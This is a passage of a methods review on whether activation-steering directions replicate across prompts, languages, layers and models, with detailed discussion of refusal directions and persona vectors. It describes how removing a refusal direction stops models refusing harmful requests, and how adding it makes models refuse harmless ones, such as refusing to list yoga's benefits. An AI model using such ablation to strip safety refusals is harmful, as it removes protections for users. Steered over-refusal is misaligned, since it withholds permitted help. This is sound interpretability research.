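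A token's logit is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that for a step at the final layer, the quadratic form is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. By the same algebra, $u^\top G\,v$ is, to first order, the weighted covariance between the logit changes that $u$ and $v$ cause. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between their effects on the logits, weighted towards likely tokens. The corrected form of the causal inner product weights all tokens equally and applies only at the final layer.

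The vectors (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of .78. If $G$ is diagonal with entries .01, .01 and 1, their weighted inner product is .04 + .04 − 1 = −.92 and each has a weighted squared length of 1.08, so their weighted cosine is −.85. With the same $G$, a step of length 1 produces a KL divergence of .5 along the third axis and .005 along the first, so a step along the first axis must be ten times as long to produce the same divergence.

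It is also possible to estimate the weighted cosine without computing $G$. Suppose we scale $u$ and $v$ so that each has a KL divergence of $\kappa$ from the unsteered model. The divergence between the two steered models is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u-v)^\top G\,(u-v) = \kappa + \kappa - u^\top G\,v = 2\kappa\,(1 - \cos_G(u, v))$$

The divergence is 0 if the directions have the same effect, $2\kappa$ if their effects are uncorrelated and $4\kappa$ if they are opposite. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses a similar divergence to compare vectors for one concept extracted from different question formats. Dividing by $2\kappa$ would also correct for dose, since two weak vectors always produce similar outputs.

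The weighting can make a large difference in practice. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that the effective rank of $G$ is only 2% to 17% of the activation's 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. Replacing $G$ with the ordinary metric in their steering method made the typical side effects in that model 1.3 times as large. In two models with 8 billion parameters, it made them 1.8 and 2.5 times as large at the early and middle layers, but made no significant difference at the deepest layers tested.

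These experiments covered only three verb forms. The approximation also fails for large steps, and $G$ changes from prompt to prompt, so one has to average over many prompts. More importantly, the approximation describes only the next token, whereas sycophancy or refusal develops over a whole reply. A high weighted cosine is a good reason to expect similar behaviour, but a steering test still has to confirm it.

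### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that steering can't identify a trait's direction depends on the matrix $M$ that converts a small steering vector $v$ into changes in the logits. It has a row for each token and a column for each of the $d$ coordinates. If its rank is below $d$, some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $Mv_0 = 0$. For any number $\beta$,

$$M(v + \beta v_0) = Mv + \beta M v_0 = Mv$$

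so $v + \beta v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. If both vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the cosine between $v$ and $v + \beta v_0$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\beta^2}$, which is .45 for $\beta = 2$ and approaches 0 as $\beta$ grows. Infinitely many directions, at almost any angle to the original, would then be indistinguishable by their outputs.

The proof's weak point is that $M$ depends on the prompt. A vector $v_0$ has no effect on behaviour only if it satisfies the equation for every prompt, and the proof doesn't show that such a vector exists. The size of $M$ doesn't guarantee that its rank is below $d$ either, since vocabularies have far more tokens than activations have coordinates.

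Venkatesh and Kurapath respond that the effective rank is low in practice, but this means that some directions have weak effects, not that they have none. They also estimate the rank from how activations vary over 200 prompts, not from how outputs change when activations are shifted. With 200 prompts, activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look inert whatever the model did. They acknowledge that they have not checked whether the directions in which activations don't vary are also the ones that don't affect outputs.

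Many directions have little effect on the output, as the low effective rank of $G$ shows, and a steering test can't detect a component whose effect is smaller than the test's margin of error.

### Whether the outputs were equivalent

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They extracted difference-of-means vectors from 50 contrast pairs per trait at the middle layer and used classifiers to score the steered text. They compared scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below .2 as negligible.

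In one experiment, a random perpendicular vector was added to each steering vector. The average $d$ was .12 in Llama and .13 in Qwen. But the steering vector is a raw average of activation differences, whereas the added vector has length 1. If the steering vector has a length of 10, the sum has a cosine of .995 with it. Similar outputs would then not be evidence about whether substantially different directions have the same effect.

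An appendix repeats the comparison using perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector, and measures distances between next-token logits. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector had. If the perpendicular vectors had no effect, this figure would be near zero. Part of the movement could be an equal shift in all logits, which wouldn't change any probabilities, but the result is hard to reconcile with a claim that most perpendicular directions don't matter.

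Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different ratio. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits only 47% to 73% as much as replacing the steering vector $v$ with a random vector $r$ of the same length. A ratio like this is expected from geometry alone, because the replacement removes $v$ and adds $r$, which is a change about $\sqrt 2$ times as long as adding one vector. If all the vectors affect the logits equally, the expected ratio is $1/\sqrt 2$, or 71%. Qwen's five ratios range from 67% to 73%.

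In the better-known result, the cosines between the principal components and the difference-of-means vectors ranged from −.54 to +.32, but text steered with one differed from text steered with the other by a $d$ of at most about .25 in absolute value. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −.54 and $d$ was only .19.

A principal component's sign is arbitrary, but it matters for steering. If Venkatesh and Kurapath's two vectors, the principal component and the raw average, controlled sentiment through what they have in common, they should have pushed it in opposite directions. Their similar scores are easier to explain if at least one of them barely affected sentiment. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't compare text steered with the principal component against unsteered text, so their results can't rule this out. A principal component also normally has length 1, so adding it may have changed the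 activations much less than adding the raw average. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) avoids both problems by aligning the signs of its principal components and rescaling their combination to the length of the difference of means.

A small observed difference is also weak evidence of equivalence when the sample is small. With 100 independent prompts per vector, the standard error of $d$ is about $\sqrt{2/100}$, or .14, and a 90% confidence interval extends .23 on either side, so even an observed $d$ of 0 would not show that the true difference is below .2. Using the same prompts for both vectors and analysing the scores as pairs narrows the interval if the scores are positively correlated.

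In a further test with prompts of different kinds, $d$ reached about .7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variable classifier scores, but extra noise would on average make $d$ smaller, because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

### Text vectors that steer images

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* makes a stronger case that directions with low cosine similarity can have similar effects. The researchers used three models that generate text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they extracted one vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images, then used each vector to steer both text and images.

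They tested every vector on 20 neutral prompts at a range of strengths. Another model was given the steered and unsteered outputs in random order and judged which was, for instance, happier. The score is the share of correct judgements, averaged over strengths. Recovery is the transferred vector's score divided by the native vector's score. The native vector is the one extracted from the same kind of output as the one being steered. In UniAR's middle layers, recovery averaged 84% for images and 74% for text.

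| Concept (UniAR, middle layers) | Cosine of text and image vectors | Recovery, text vector on images | Recovery, image vector on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | .60 | 1.00 | .47 |
| Emotion | .47 | 1.05 | .99 |
| Age | .31 | 1.29 | .74 |
| Cleanness | .20 | .94 | .92 |
| Chaos | .14 | .77 | .90 |
| Depth | .03 | .85 | .96 |
| Size | −.02 | .73 | .18 |
| Left or right | −.02 | .07 | not meaningful |

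The two vectors for depth (near or far) are almost perpendicular, and noise doesn't explain this, because the split-half cosines in UniAR are at least .91. The part they share is also too small to explain the text vector's effect on images. At strength 15, the highest used on images, the text vector moves the activation only about .45 units along the image vector, whose own strengths ranged from 2 to 10. The two vectors seem to produce a similar result in different ways. Colour has the highest cosine but less than half the native effect on text.

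Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was .38. It was .76 for text vectors on UniAR's images, but only .17 for image vectors on its text. In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, it was slightly negative for images, and .47 and .69 for text. Those last two values depend heavily on the denominator of the recovery ratio. They fall to .04 and .35 when cosine is correlated with the transferred vector's own score instead of with recovery, while UniAR's .76 rises to .80. Cosine therefore predicted transfer well in only one of the six cases.

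Recovery is also a rough measure of equal effect. Each setting had its own range of strengths, extending to the point where outputs broke down, so the transferred vectors were often applied more strongly than the native ones. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, average recovery on images exceeded 100%, mostly because the native image vectors were weak, scoring about .44 in the middle layers compared with .83 in UniAR. The judge scored only the target concept. Averaged over concepts, output quality declined about equally under native and transferred vectors, except that image vectors damaged text more in Emu3.5 and Liquid.

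### Similar vectors without a measurable effect

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* includes the opposite case, vectors that resemble one another but don't change behaviour. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They counted a model's written reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the hint, and extracted vectors by contrasting faithful and unfaithful reasoning.

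The Qwen-3.5 9B vectors, whose cosines ranged from .30 to .64, came from three sets of questions and from all three combined. Steering had almost no effect on two of the sets. On the third, GPQA, it raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 5 percentage points. With 136 test questions, the 90% interval runs from about −2 to +12 points, so the study did not detect an effect but could have missed one. The vectors also came from different layers. The researchers chose each layer using a classifier that fitted its training data perfectly, a criterion they call weak. Better layers might have given a clearer effect.

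In the larger Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint from 62% to 89% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model followed the hint about as often as before, so the vector did more than draw attention to it. Four ways of constructing the vector gave increases of 24 to 28 percentage points.

The researchers also found that vectors made by optimization were nearly perpendicular to difference-of-means vectors, with absolute cosines of at most .04, and concluded that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction. However, they measured those cosines for vectors from GPQA, where the difference-of-means vector raised mentions of the hint by only 6 ± 9 points. Two vectors that barely change behaviour will have similar effects whatever the angle between them. Cosines for the MMLU vectors would be a much better test.

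How well a transferred vector worked depended mostly on the questions used to test it. Across datasets, its effect correlated at .97 with the effect of the vector extracted from the test set, but at only .22 with its own effect on the questions it was extracted from. Part of the .97 comes from shared measurement noise, but the pattern remained when the researchers used separate halves of the test questions. Two vectors can look equivalent because almost any vector works on an easy test set. Steering with random directions at the same dose would show how easy the test set is.

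### Reading cosine and behaviour together

When two directions have a cosine near their split-half ceiling and the same effects at matched dose, the finding has replicated for the model and prompts tested. Among Luo and colleagues' relabelled sycophancy directions, cosine with the original and size of effect had a rank correlation of .94, so this agreement is common within one layer. The agreement doesn't establish what the directions represent. In Moshi, the "angry" and "surprise" directions are similar, and each made speech sound happy more than it produced the emotion it was named for, so "happy" would be a better name for either based on its effect.

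If the cosine is high but the effects differ, the first things to check are whether the dose and the layer were the same for both directions. If they were, the directions differ in function. The small part they don't share must affect the later layers, and the output-weighted cosine should be lower than the ordinary one.

If two directions have equal effects but a low cosine similarity, the model may have several routes to one behaviour, as the depth vectors suggest. The measure may also be too coarse to show a difference, as with refusal directions that all push refusal rates close to 100%. Testing at a lower strength and comparing side effects can help distinguish these explanations. Similarly, persona vectors from early in training can still steer the finished model, but this does not show that the direction stayed the same.

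If two directions have a low cosine and different effects on behaviour, that is good evidence against replication, provided that both split-half ceilings are high. If neither direction has any effect, the steering test is uninformative, and only the geometric comparison remains.

### Running an equivalence test

An ordinary significance test can't show that two effects are equal, because a small study will often find no significant difference between very different effects. An equivalence test assumes that the effects differ meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. The researcher sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and concludes that the effects are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Drug regulators use this procedure to decide whether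 a generic medicine is absorbed like the original.

The researcher has to fix the margin before anyone sees the results, and it should be small compared with the effect. Suppose steering with an established refusal direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 45%. A fifth of that effect would give a margin of 8 percentage points. The researcher matches the second direction's dose on neutral text and steers with both directions on the same 400 requests. The second direction produces refusals on 43% of the requests, and the outcomes differ between the two directions on 15% of them. The standard error of the paired difference is about $\sqrt{.15/400}$, or 1.9 points. The 90% interval therefore runs from −5.2 to +1.2 points, which is within the margin, so the directions pass.

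With only 50 requests and the same percentages, the interval would run from −11 to +7 points, which shows neither equivalence nor a difference. An 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero requires about $8.6\,s^2/m^2$ prompts, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $m$ is the margin. In the example, this is about 200 requests.

Both directions must also outperform no steering and random directions at the same dose. Otherwise, two useless directions could pass. Side effects and text quality need their own margins. Claiming that the directions match on every measure requires each interval to lie within its margin, but doesn't require a correction for multiple tests. Repeating the comparison at two or three doses guards against a match that appears only when the dose is too weak to matter or strong enough to push the behaviour to its maximum.

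Setting the criteria in advance can leave many cases undecided. Sadeghi and Becker mapped directions between models and measured how much of the receiving model's own performance the mapped directions retained. They counted at least 80% as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the difference of means retained a smaller share of its steering effect than the detecting direction did of its accuracy above chance. Only three pairs met the criteria for a definite classification, and Sadeghi and Becker reported the other nine as inconclusive.

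## How well refusal directions replicate

Refusal is a good behaviour for trying these tests because several teams have extracted directions for it from different prompts, languages and models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) contrasted 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction, then kept the one that changed refusal most without otherwise changing the model's behaviour. Removing that direction from a model's activations largely stopped it refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one steered model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

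The effect therefore replicated in 13 models, but each model had its own vector in its own coordinates, so this doesn't show that the models share a direction. Arditi and colleagues picked each vector for its effect, so the result shows that one direction is enough to control refusal in each model. Other directions might also control it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad et al.) splits refusals into 11 categories drawn from four datasets. Seven involve safety or professional boundaries: two categories of general harmful requests, each from a different dataset, plus hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice, and XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The other four cover requests that treat the model as a person, need an ability it lacks, leave out essential information, or have no definite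 answer.

In Gemma-2-9B, directions extracted from repeated samples of 32 prompts of each kind from one category had average cosines of .956 to .990 with each other. Overlap between the samples raises some of these values a little. For instance, the hate speech category has only 47 usable prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 17. Correcting for this would lower its cosine from .989 to about .97 at worst.

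The cosines between categories range from −.06 to .92 and are typically .4 to .6. The ceilings are so high that correcting for attenuation would raise a cosine of .50 to at most about .52, so sampling noise explains almost none of the difference between categories.

The refusal direction also depends on the dataset. Joad and colleagues pooled 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 harmless ones that it answered. Directions from separate small samples of this pool had a cosine of .92 with each other, but averaged only .70 with a direction from XSTest. The XSTest direction came from 161 refused and 194 answered prompts, so it contains little noise, and noise alone would lower the cosine only to about .96. Corrected for noise, the cosine is .73, an angle of about 43 degrees.

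It is also unclear whether these directions represent refusal or harm. Harm can be left out of the comparison by contrasting harmless prompts that the model mistakenly refuses with harmless prompts that it answers. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about .10 with the usual refusal direction, although its split-half cosine was .77. Contrasting refused and answered harmful prompts gave a direction with a cosine of .47 to the usual one. But both directions use the refused harmful prompts, and sharing one set of examples can by itself produce a cosine of about .5.

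The usual refusal direction therefore seems to depend mostly on whether a request is harmful, which fits Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), they also found that when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) suppresses refusal, the model may still represent the request as harmful.

### The shared benign prompts

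Ten of the 11 categories take their benign prompts from the same pool. A shared control set can give unrelated directions a cosine of about .5, so the typical values of .4 to .6 are not by themselves evidence that different refusals have anything in common. The other category, XSTest, has its own benign prompts, and its values are lower when the published cosines are averaged by group.

| Categories compared | Both use the shared benign pool | One is XSTest, with its own benign prompts |
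|---|---|---|
| Two safety categories | .77 (15 pairs) | .55 (6 pairs) |
| One safety, one non-safety | .47 (24 pairs) | .12 (4 pairs) |
| Two non-safety categories | .64 (6 pairs) | none |

The average similarity between safety and non-safety refusals is .47, about what the shared pool alone would produce. Without the shared pool, it falls to .12, although the similarity among safety categories is still .55. However, the right-hand column depends entirely on XSTest, which differs from the other categories in more than its controls.

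The source of the prompts also matters. The shared benign prompts come from WildGuardMix, while the four non-safety categories come from another dataset, CoCoNot. Any difference in style between the two datasets becomes part of all four directions, and of the direction for CoCoNot's safety requests, which has an average cosine of .64 with the four. That average is .48 for the SorryBench categories and .24 for the harmful requests from WildGuardMix itself. Style doesn't fully explain these similarities, though, because the direction for CoCoNot's safety requests is even closer to the SorryBench directions, at .85.

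To find out how much the control set contributes, one could add categories that the model has no reason to refuse, such as travel questions or recipes, and extract their directions against the same benign pool. If these directions also had cosines of about .5 with the refusal directions, the control set would be enough to explain the typical values. One could also write separate benign prompts to match each category. Different random samples of the existing pool would not be enough, because they would all have nearly the same average activation.

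### Refusals with matched controls

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used matched controls to compare refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. In one example, the knowledge-based prompt asks for a fictional character's phone number, and its control asks for the Library of Congress's number. The safety-based prompt asks for a named neighbour's number, and its control asks for the number of the building's management office. All six models in the main study refused the first prompt of each pair and answered the control.

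In these models, the two refusal directions had a cosine of .70 to .79 at the layer where they were most alike. That cosine was .78 and .72 in two newer models, and .76 in one of them with 125 sets based on XSTest. These results replicate the similarity between the two directions, but not the directions themselves.

These cosines are far above .12, and a shared control can't explain them, though choosing the layer with the highest cosine inflates them somewhat. Son and colleagues also tested whether the shared wording of the prompts was responsible. In raw activations, the two kinds of refusal were less similar than the two kinds of control at every layer (cosines of .90 and .94 in Llama, for example), so the templates don't make refusals look especially alike.

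Even with this control, the two directions can share something other than refusal. Subtraction cancels the wording that a refused prompt shares with its control, but not a change that occurs in both pairs. In the phone number example, both refused prompts name an individual and both controls name an institution. If many sets follow this pattern, both directions include the difference between individuals and institutions. Using equal numbers of refused and answered prompts about individuals would remove it.

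The significance test in the paper can show that the two directions differ, but not that they are aligned. Son and colleagues randomly swapped the knowledge and safety labels within each set and recomputed the cosine. This mixes the two types, so both shuffled directions approach the same average and their cosine approaches 1. A better baseline would use other edits to the same templates, such as a change of topic that doesn't affect whether the model answers.

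They also report that each unit direction has a projection of .92 to .95 on the line halfway between the two. This is the cosine in another form. For two unit vectors with a cosine of $c$, the projection is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

which is .92 for a cosine of .70 and .95 for .79.

Their classifiers transferred better one way than the other, a difference that a cosine can't reveal because it is symmetric. A classifier trained to distinguish safety-based refusals from their controls was right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge-based ones. A classifier trained on the knowledge-based set was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety-based set, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the gap may come from the classifiers' cut-off scores rather than their directions, because a cut-off that suits one type of prompt may be too high or too low for the other. Testing whether refused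 prompts rank above answered ones would avoid that problem.

### Similar refusal rates for different reasons

At the highest steering strength that Joad and colleagues used, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse nearly everything. But at just under a third of that strength, the four non-safety directions made it refuse 38% to 40% of harmless prompts, while the safety directions made it refuse 56% to 82%.

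Much of this difference comes from how strongly each direction was applied. Gemma refused 66% of harmless prompts when steered with the direction for help with crimes at the lower strength, and the same share with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person at twice that strength. It refused 98% and 100% of harmful prompts, respectively. At these strengths, the two directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, which supports the view of Joad and colleagues that steering works like a single control.

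In at least one case, a direction worked in Gemma but its equivalent in Qwen-7B had almost no effect on refusal rates. Steered with the direction from incomplete requests, Qwen-7B refused 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones, on a test set where both rates are 50% without steering.

The reasons for refusing differ between directions and don't fully replicate between models. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma always cite its own limitations. With the equivalent directions in Llama and Qwen, the most common reason was safety (48% of refusals in Llama and 64% in Qwen). These percentages come from only 25 prompts per direction.

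Categories of refusal could differ simply because their prompts are about different subjects. Joad and colleagues therefore sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every category covers many of them. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then extracted new directions and used them to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its limitations from 6 to 26. The other five rewrites changed the number of refusals with the intended reason by between −3 and +7, which could be chance, so the claim that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing rests largely on one rewrite.

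Removing a direction is a stricter test of whether all refusals depend on it. After Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from Gemma, the model no longer refused any of the test prompts about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics. It still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety categories, all of which it had refused before, so these refusals must depend partly on something else.

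The effect of removing a refusal direction varies greatly with the sample of prompts used to extract it. On a mixed test set, removing Gemma's direction for harmful requests from WildGuardMix ended about 2% of refusals, while removing a direction extracted from another selection of prompts in that dataset ended 76%. In Qwen-7B, removing each of five directions extracted from different random draws of the same prompt mixture ended between 17% and 64%. The high cosines within categories don't reflect this variation, so a claim that a refusal direction replicates also requires removal tests with several samples.

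Joad and colleagues tried to explain why the directions have similar effects by breaking them down into sparse-autoencoder features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that most often fired on refused prompts but not on answered ones. Nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists at each of the three layers tested. But with lists this long, many features may barely distinguish refused from answered prompts, so the overlap is weak evidence for a shared core. Measuring how much each shared feature contributes to the directions would give stronger evidence.

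### A cone of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal occupies a whole region of activation space. Instead of averaging activations, they used optimization to search for perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

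controls refusal, apart from the one where all the weights are zero. Adding such a direction should make the model refuse more, and removing it should make the model refuse less without changing its answers to harmless requests. The weights can't be negative because reversing a direction would reverse its effect. The combinations form a cone with the vectors $b_i$ as its edges. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions.

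If refusal has this structure, two refusal directions can both be right even if their cosine is low. Two edges of the cone have a cosine of 0, yet both control refusal. Two directions picked at random from a five-dimensional cone would have an average cosine of about .70. The cone could therefore explain why many of the directions in the study by Joad and colleagues are only moderately similar but have similar effects on refusal rates.

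Two directions at right angles may still depend on each other, because later layers can compute one from the other. Removing one may then change how strongly the model represents the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that don't affect one another this way in any layer. They still found several that control refusal, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than a low cosine.

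Some agreement in behaviour was inevitable, though, because their search used target texts that the model had produced under interventions with its difference-of-means direction. The search therefore favoured directions that reproduce the effects of that one. An optimizer may also find a direction that triggers refusals even though ordinary prompts never move activations along it. Measuring how far harmful prompts move activations along each edge of the cone would show whether the model uses every edge.

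The side effects also differ, and refusal rates do not measure them. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a single optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7.

Comparing two cones is harder than comparing two directions. Principal angles compare only the subspaces that the cones span. A cone and its opposite span the same subspace, so their principal angles are all zero, even though one contains directions that increase refusal and the other directions that reduce it. A replication would have to show that directions inside the second cone have the expected effect, as well as that the subspaces match.

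### Refusal directions in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same direction to refuse in different languages. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and extracted a direction for each language. Within a model, these directions share the same coordinates, so they can be compared without rotation. In three models, the directions were approximately parallel, with the highest cosines near the layer that the reference direction came from.

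The directions also had matching effects on behaviour. Removing a direction extracted from English, German, Chinese or Thai largely ended refusals in every language in which the model normally refused harmful requests. Yoruba was the main exception. The three models answered 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba without intervention, and the direction extracted from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages.

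Wang and colleagues may somewhat overstate the similarity, because the prompts in different languages are translations of the same originals. Directions from related texts can share sampling errors, as Said and colleagues found with back-translated messages. Using different original prompts for each language would avoid these shared errors.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In the one model tested, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. The Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −.01 with English at layer 30, the layer used to extract the English direction. But when Ivanova compared other layers, alignment was strongest around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik.

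The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Wang and colleagues limit their claim to languages in which the model reliably refuses, answering at most 10% of harmful requests. Ivanova's model answered 5% in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The last three all exceed 10%, but the Belarusian direction still matches the English one, so the similarity can extend beyond the 10% limit.

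Comparing directions at a single fixed layer can make a replication fail even when both languages use the same direction. Suppose that at layer 30, the Bashkir contrast between harmful and harmless prompts consists of 1 unit along the English refusal direction and 10 units of unrelated differences. Its cosine with the English direction is then about .10. If the refusal component grows to 10 units by layer 37 while the rest stays the same, the cosine rises to .71. A researcher who looked only at layer 30 would wrongly conclude that Bashkir has a different refusal direction, when the model forms the same direction in later layers.

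Ivanova's steering results also suggest that the extraction failed, rather than that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir. Removing the English direction eliminated about 80% of the few refusals that remained in Bashkir and 90% of those in Tajik, so refusals in these languages seem to depend on that direction. But removing the direction extracted from Bashkir reduced the share of harmful Bashkir requests that the model answered, from 88% to 72%, so this direction doesn't behave like a refusal direction.

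Extracting a direction is difficult in a language with so few refusals, because the model answers most of the harmful prompts. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts were also poorly separated in Bashkir, so its direction may be very noisy. If the split-half cosine were .20 for Bashkir and .98 for English, the expected cosine between the two extracted directions would be only .44, even if the underlying directions were identical. Translation errors could weaken the contrast further, and Ivanova had the least confidence in the checks on the Bashkir translations.

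Searching all layers for the best match creates the opposite risk, because with dozens of layers and five token positions, the highest of several hundred cosines may be well above zero by chance. To guard against this, researchers can choose the layer on one part of the data and measure the cosine on the rest, as Said and colleagues did. Running the same search for an unrelated contrast in Bashkir, such as questions versus commands, would show how high the best cosine is likely to be without a shared refusal direction.

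## How well persona vectors replicate

Extracting a persona vector takes more steps than extracting a refusal direction because it uses replies that the model writes in character, rather than prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless. Two teams can make different choices at each step. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and later teams have adapted it.

### Where the extraction can vary

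In the procedure Lu and colleagues describe, the researcher starts with a description of a trait, such as "sycophantic". A frontier language model turns it into five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question), with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers a set of questions under every prompt, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researcher then averages the activations over all tokens of the replies that pass and takes the difference of means.

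The first source of variation is the wording of the prompts. Feng and colleagues varied which model wrote the prompts, then used the resulting vectors to steer the same Llama model. When a model with about one billion parameters wrote them, steering scored 8.93 on the study's personality test, compared with 8.39 for simply prompting the Llama model, so a weak prompt writer is good enough for steering. But steering scores don't show whether the vectors point the same way, which would require the cosines between vectors from different writers' prompts.

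Extracting a direction also requires the model to act out the trait. Geng and colleagues tried to extract directions for 402 pairs of opposite traits. When they named only the trait, 37% of the pairs produced too few usable replies. In 18 of the 54 pairs with a harmful side, that side had too few because the model refused to act it out. When they asked for a fictional character known for the trait, only 4% of all pairs failed. Two teams may therefore average very different replies if one asks for cruelty and the other asks for a cruel character.

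Geng and colleagues' data also provide the closest thing to a ceiling on the similarity between persona vectors for the same trait. Directions for one trait from two different pairs of characters had a median similarity of .595. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two directions that each average five pairs of characters would have a similarity of about .88. Geng and colleagues also compared the direction from one pair with the average of the other four. The median similarity was .747, while the formula predicts .71, so .88 may be slightly too low for new characters. But all the characters responded to the same ten scenarios, and the similarity would probably be lower with new scenarios.

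The judge seems to matter less. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and re-extracted the vectors for four traits. The old and new vectors for each trait had a cosine of at least .93. If both judges filtered the same replies, the vectors share many of their examples, and the comparison tests only the filter. In a check by Geng and colleagues, human raters thought that 6% of the replies that passed the filter showed the opposite trait. Such errors usually have little effect on the vector's direction. If 6% of the replies on each side belong on the other, the difference between the means is 12% shorter but on average points the same way.

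Averaging over tokens also requires choosing a maximum reply length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues stopped replies at 64 tokens, while Geng and colleagues allowed 300. If a model shows a trait mainly in its opening words, averaging over a long reply dilutes the trait with whatever the model discusses afterwards.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked vectors for "evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous" through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens. A model at this stage doesn't follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and let the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They combined 20 such situations with five descriptions, for 100 prompts per persona.

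The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of training. Before that, the model either wrote incoherent text or failed to express the trait. The "evil" vector steered the model well almost from the start, while the "humorous" vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. How often the model expressed a trait on request did not predict how well that trait's vector steered it.

The cosine between each checkpoint's vector and the one from the end of pretraining starts at about .3 and rises steadily. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints are much more alike, but small changes add up, so this doesn't show that the first and last vectors match. There are 14 steps from the checkpoint at 13 billion tokens to the last one. If the vector turned in an unrelated direction at each step, with a cosine of .92 between neighbours, the first and last would have a cosine of .92^14, or .31.

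Noise may explain some of the gap, since an early checkpoint produces fewer usable replies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't report split-half cosines. If these were .50 for an early vector and .95 for the final one, noise alone would lower the expected cosine from 1 to .69, which is less than half of the drop to .3.

The early vectors nevertheless steer the finished chat model, and those from later checkpoints generally steer it more strongly. This is evidence that the activation space did not rotate completely during training, because an early direction would then be arbitrary in the finished model. It is weaker evidence that the direction persisted, because a vector only partly aligned with the final one can still steer. The strength used for "evil" on the chat model was .55 of a typical activation's length. At that strength, a vector with a cosine of .3 to the final one moves the activation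 by .17 of that length along the final vector and .52 perpendicular to it. In the sycophancy experiment of Luo and colleagues, directions with a cosine near .3 to the real one had 73% of its effect.

One could split the early vector into a component of .17 along the final vector and a component of .52 perpendicular to it. Steering with each component separately would show whether the early vector's effect comes from its overlap with the final one. If the perpendicular component also makes the model evil, the early checkpoint contained a second usable direction that the final extraction missed.

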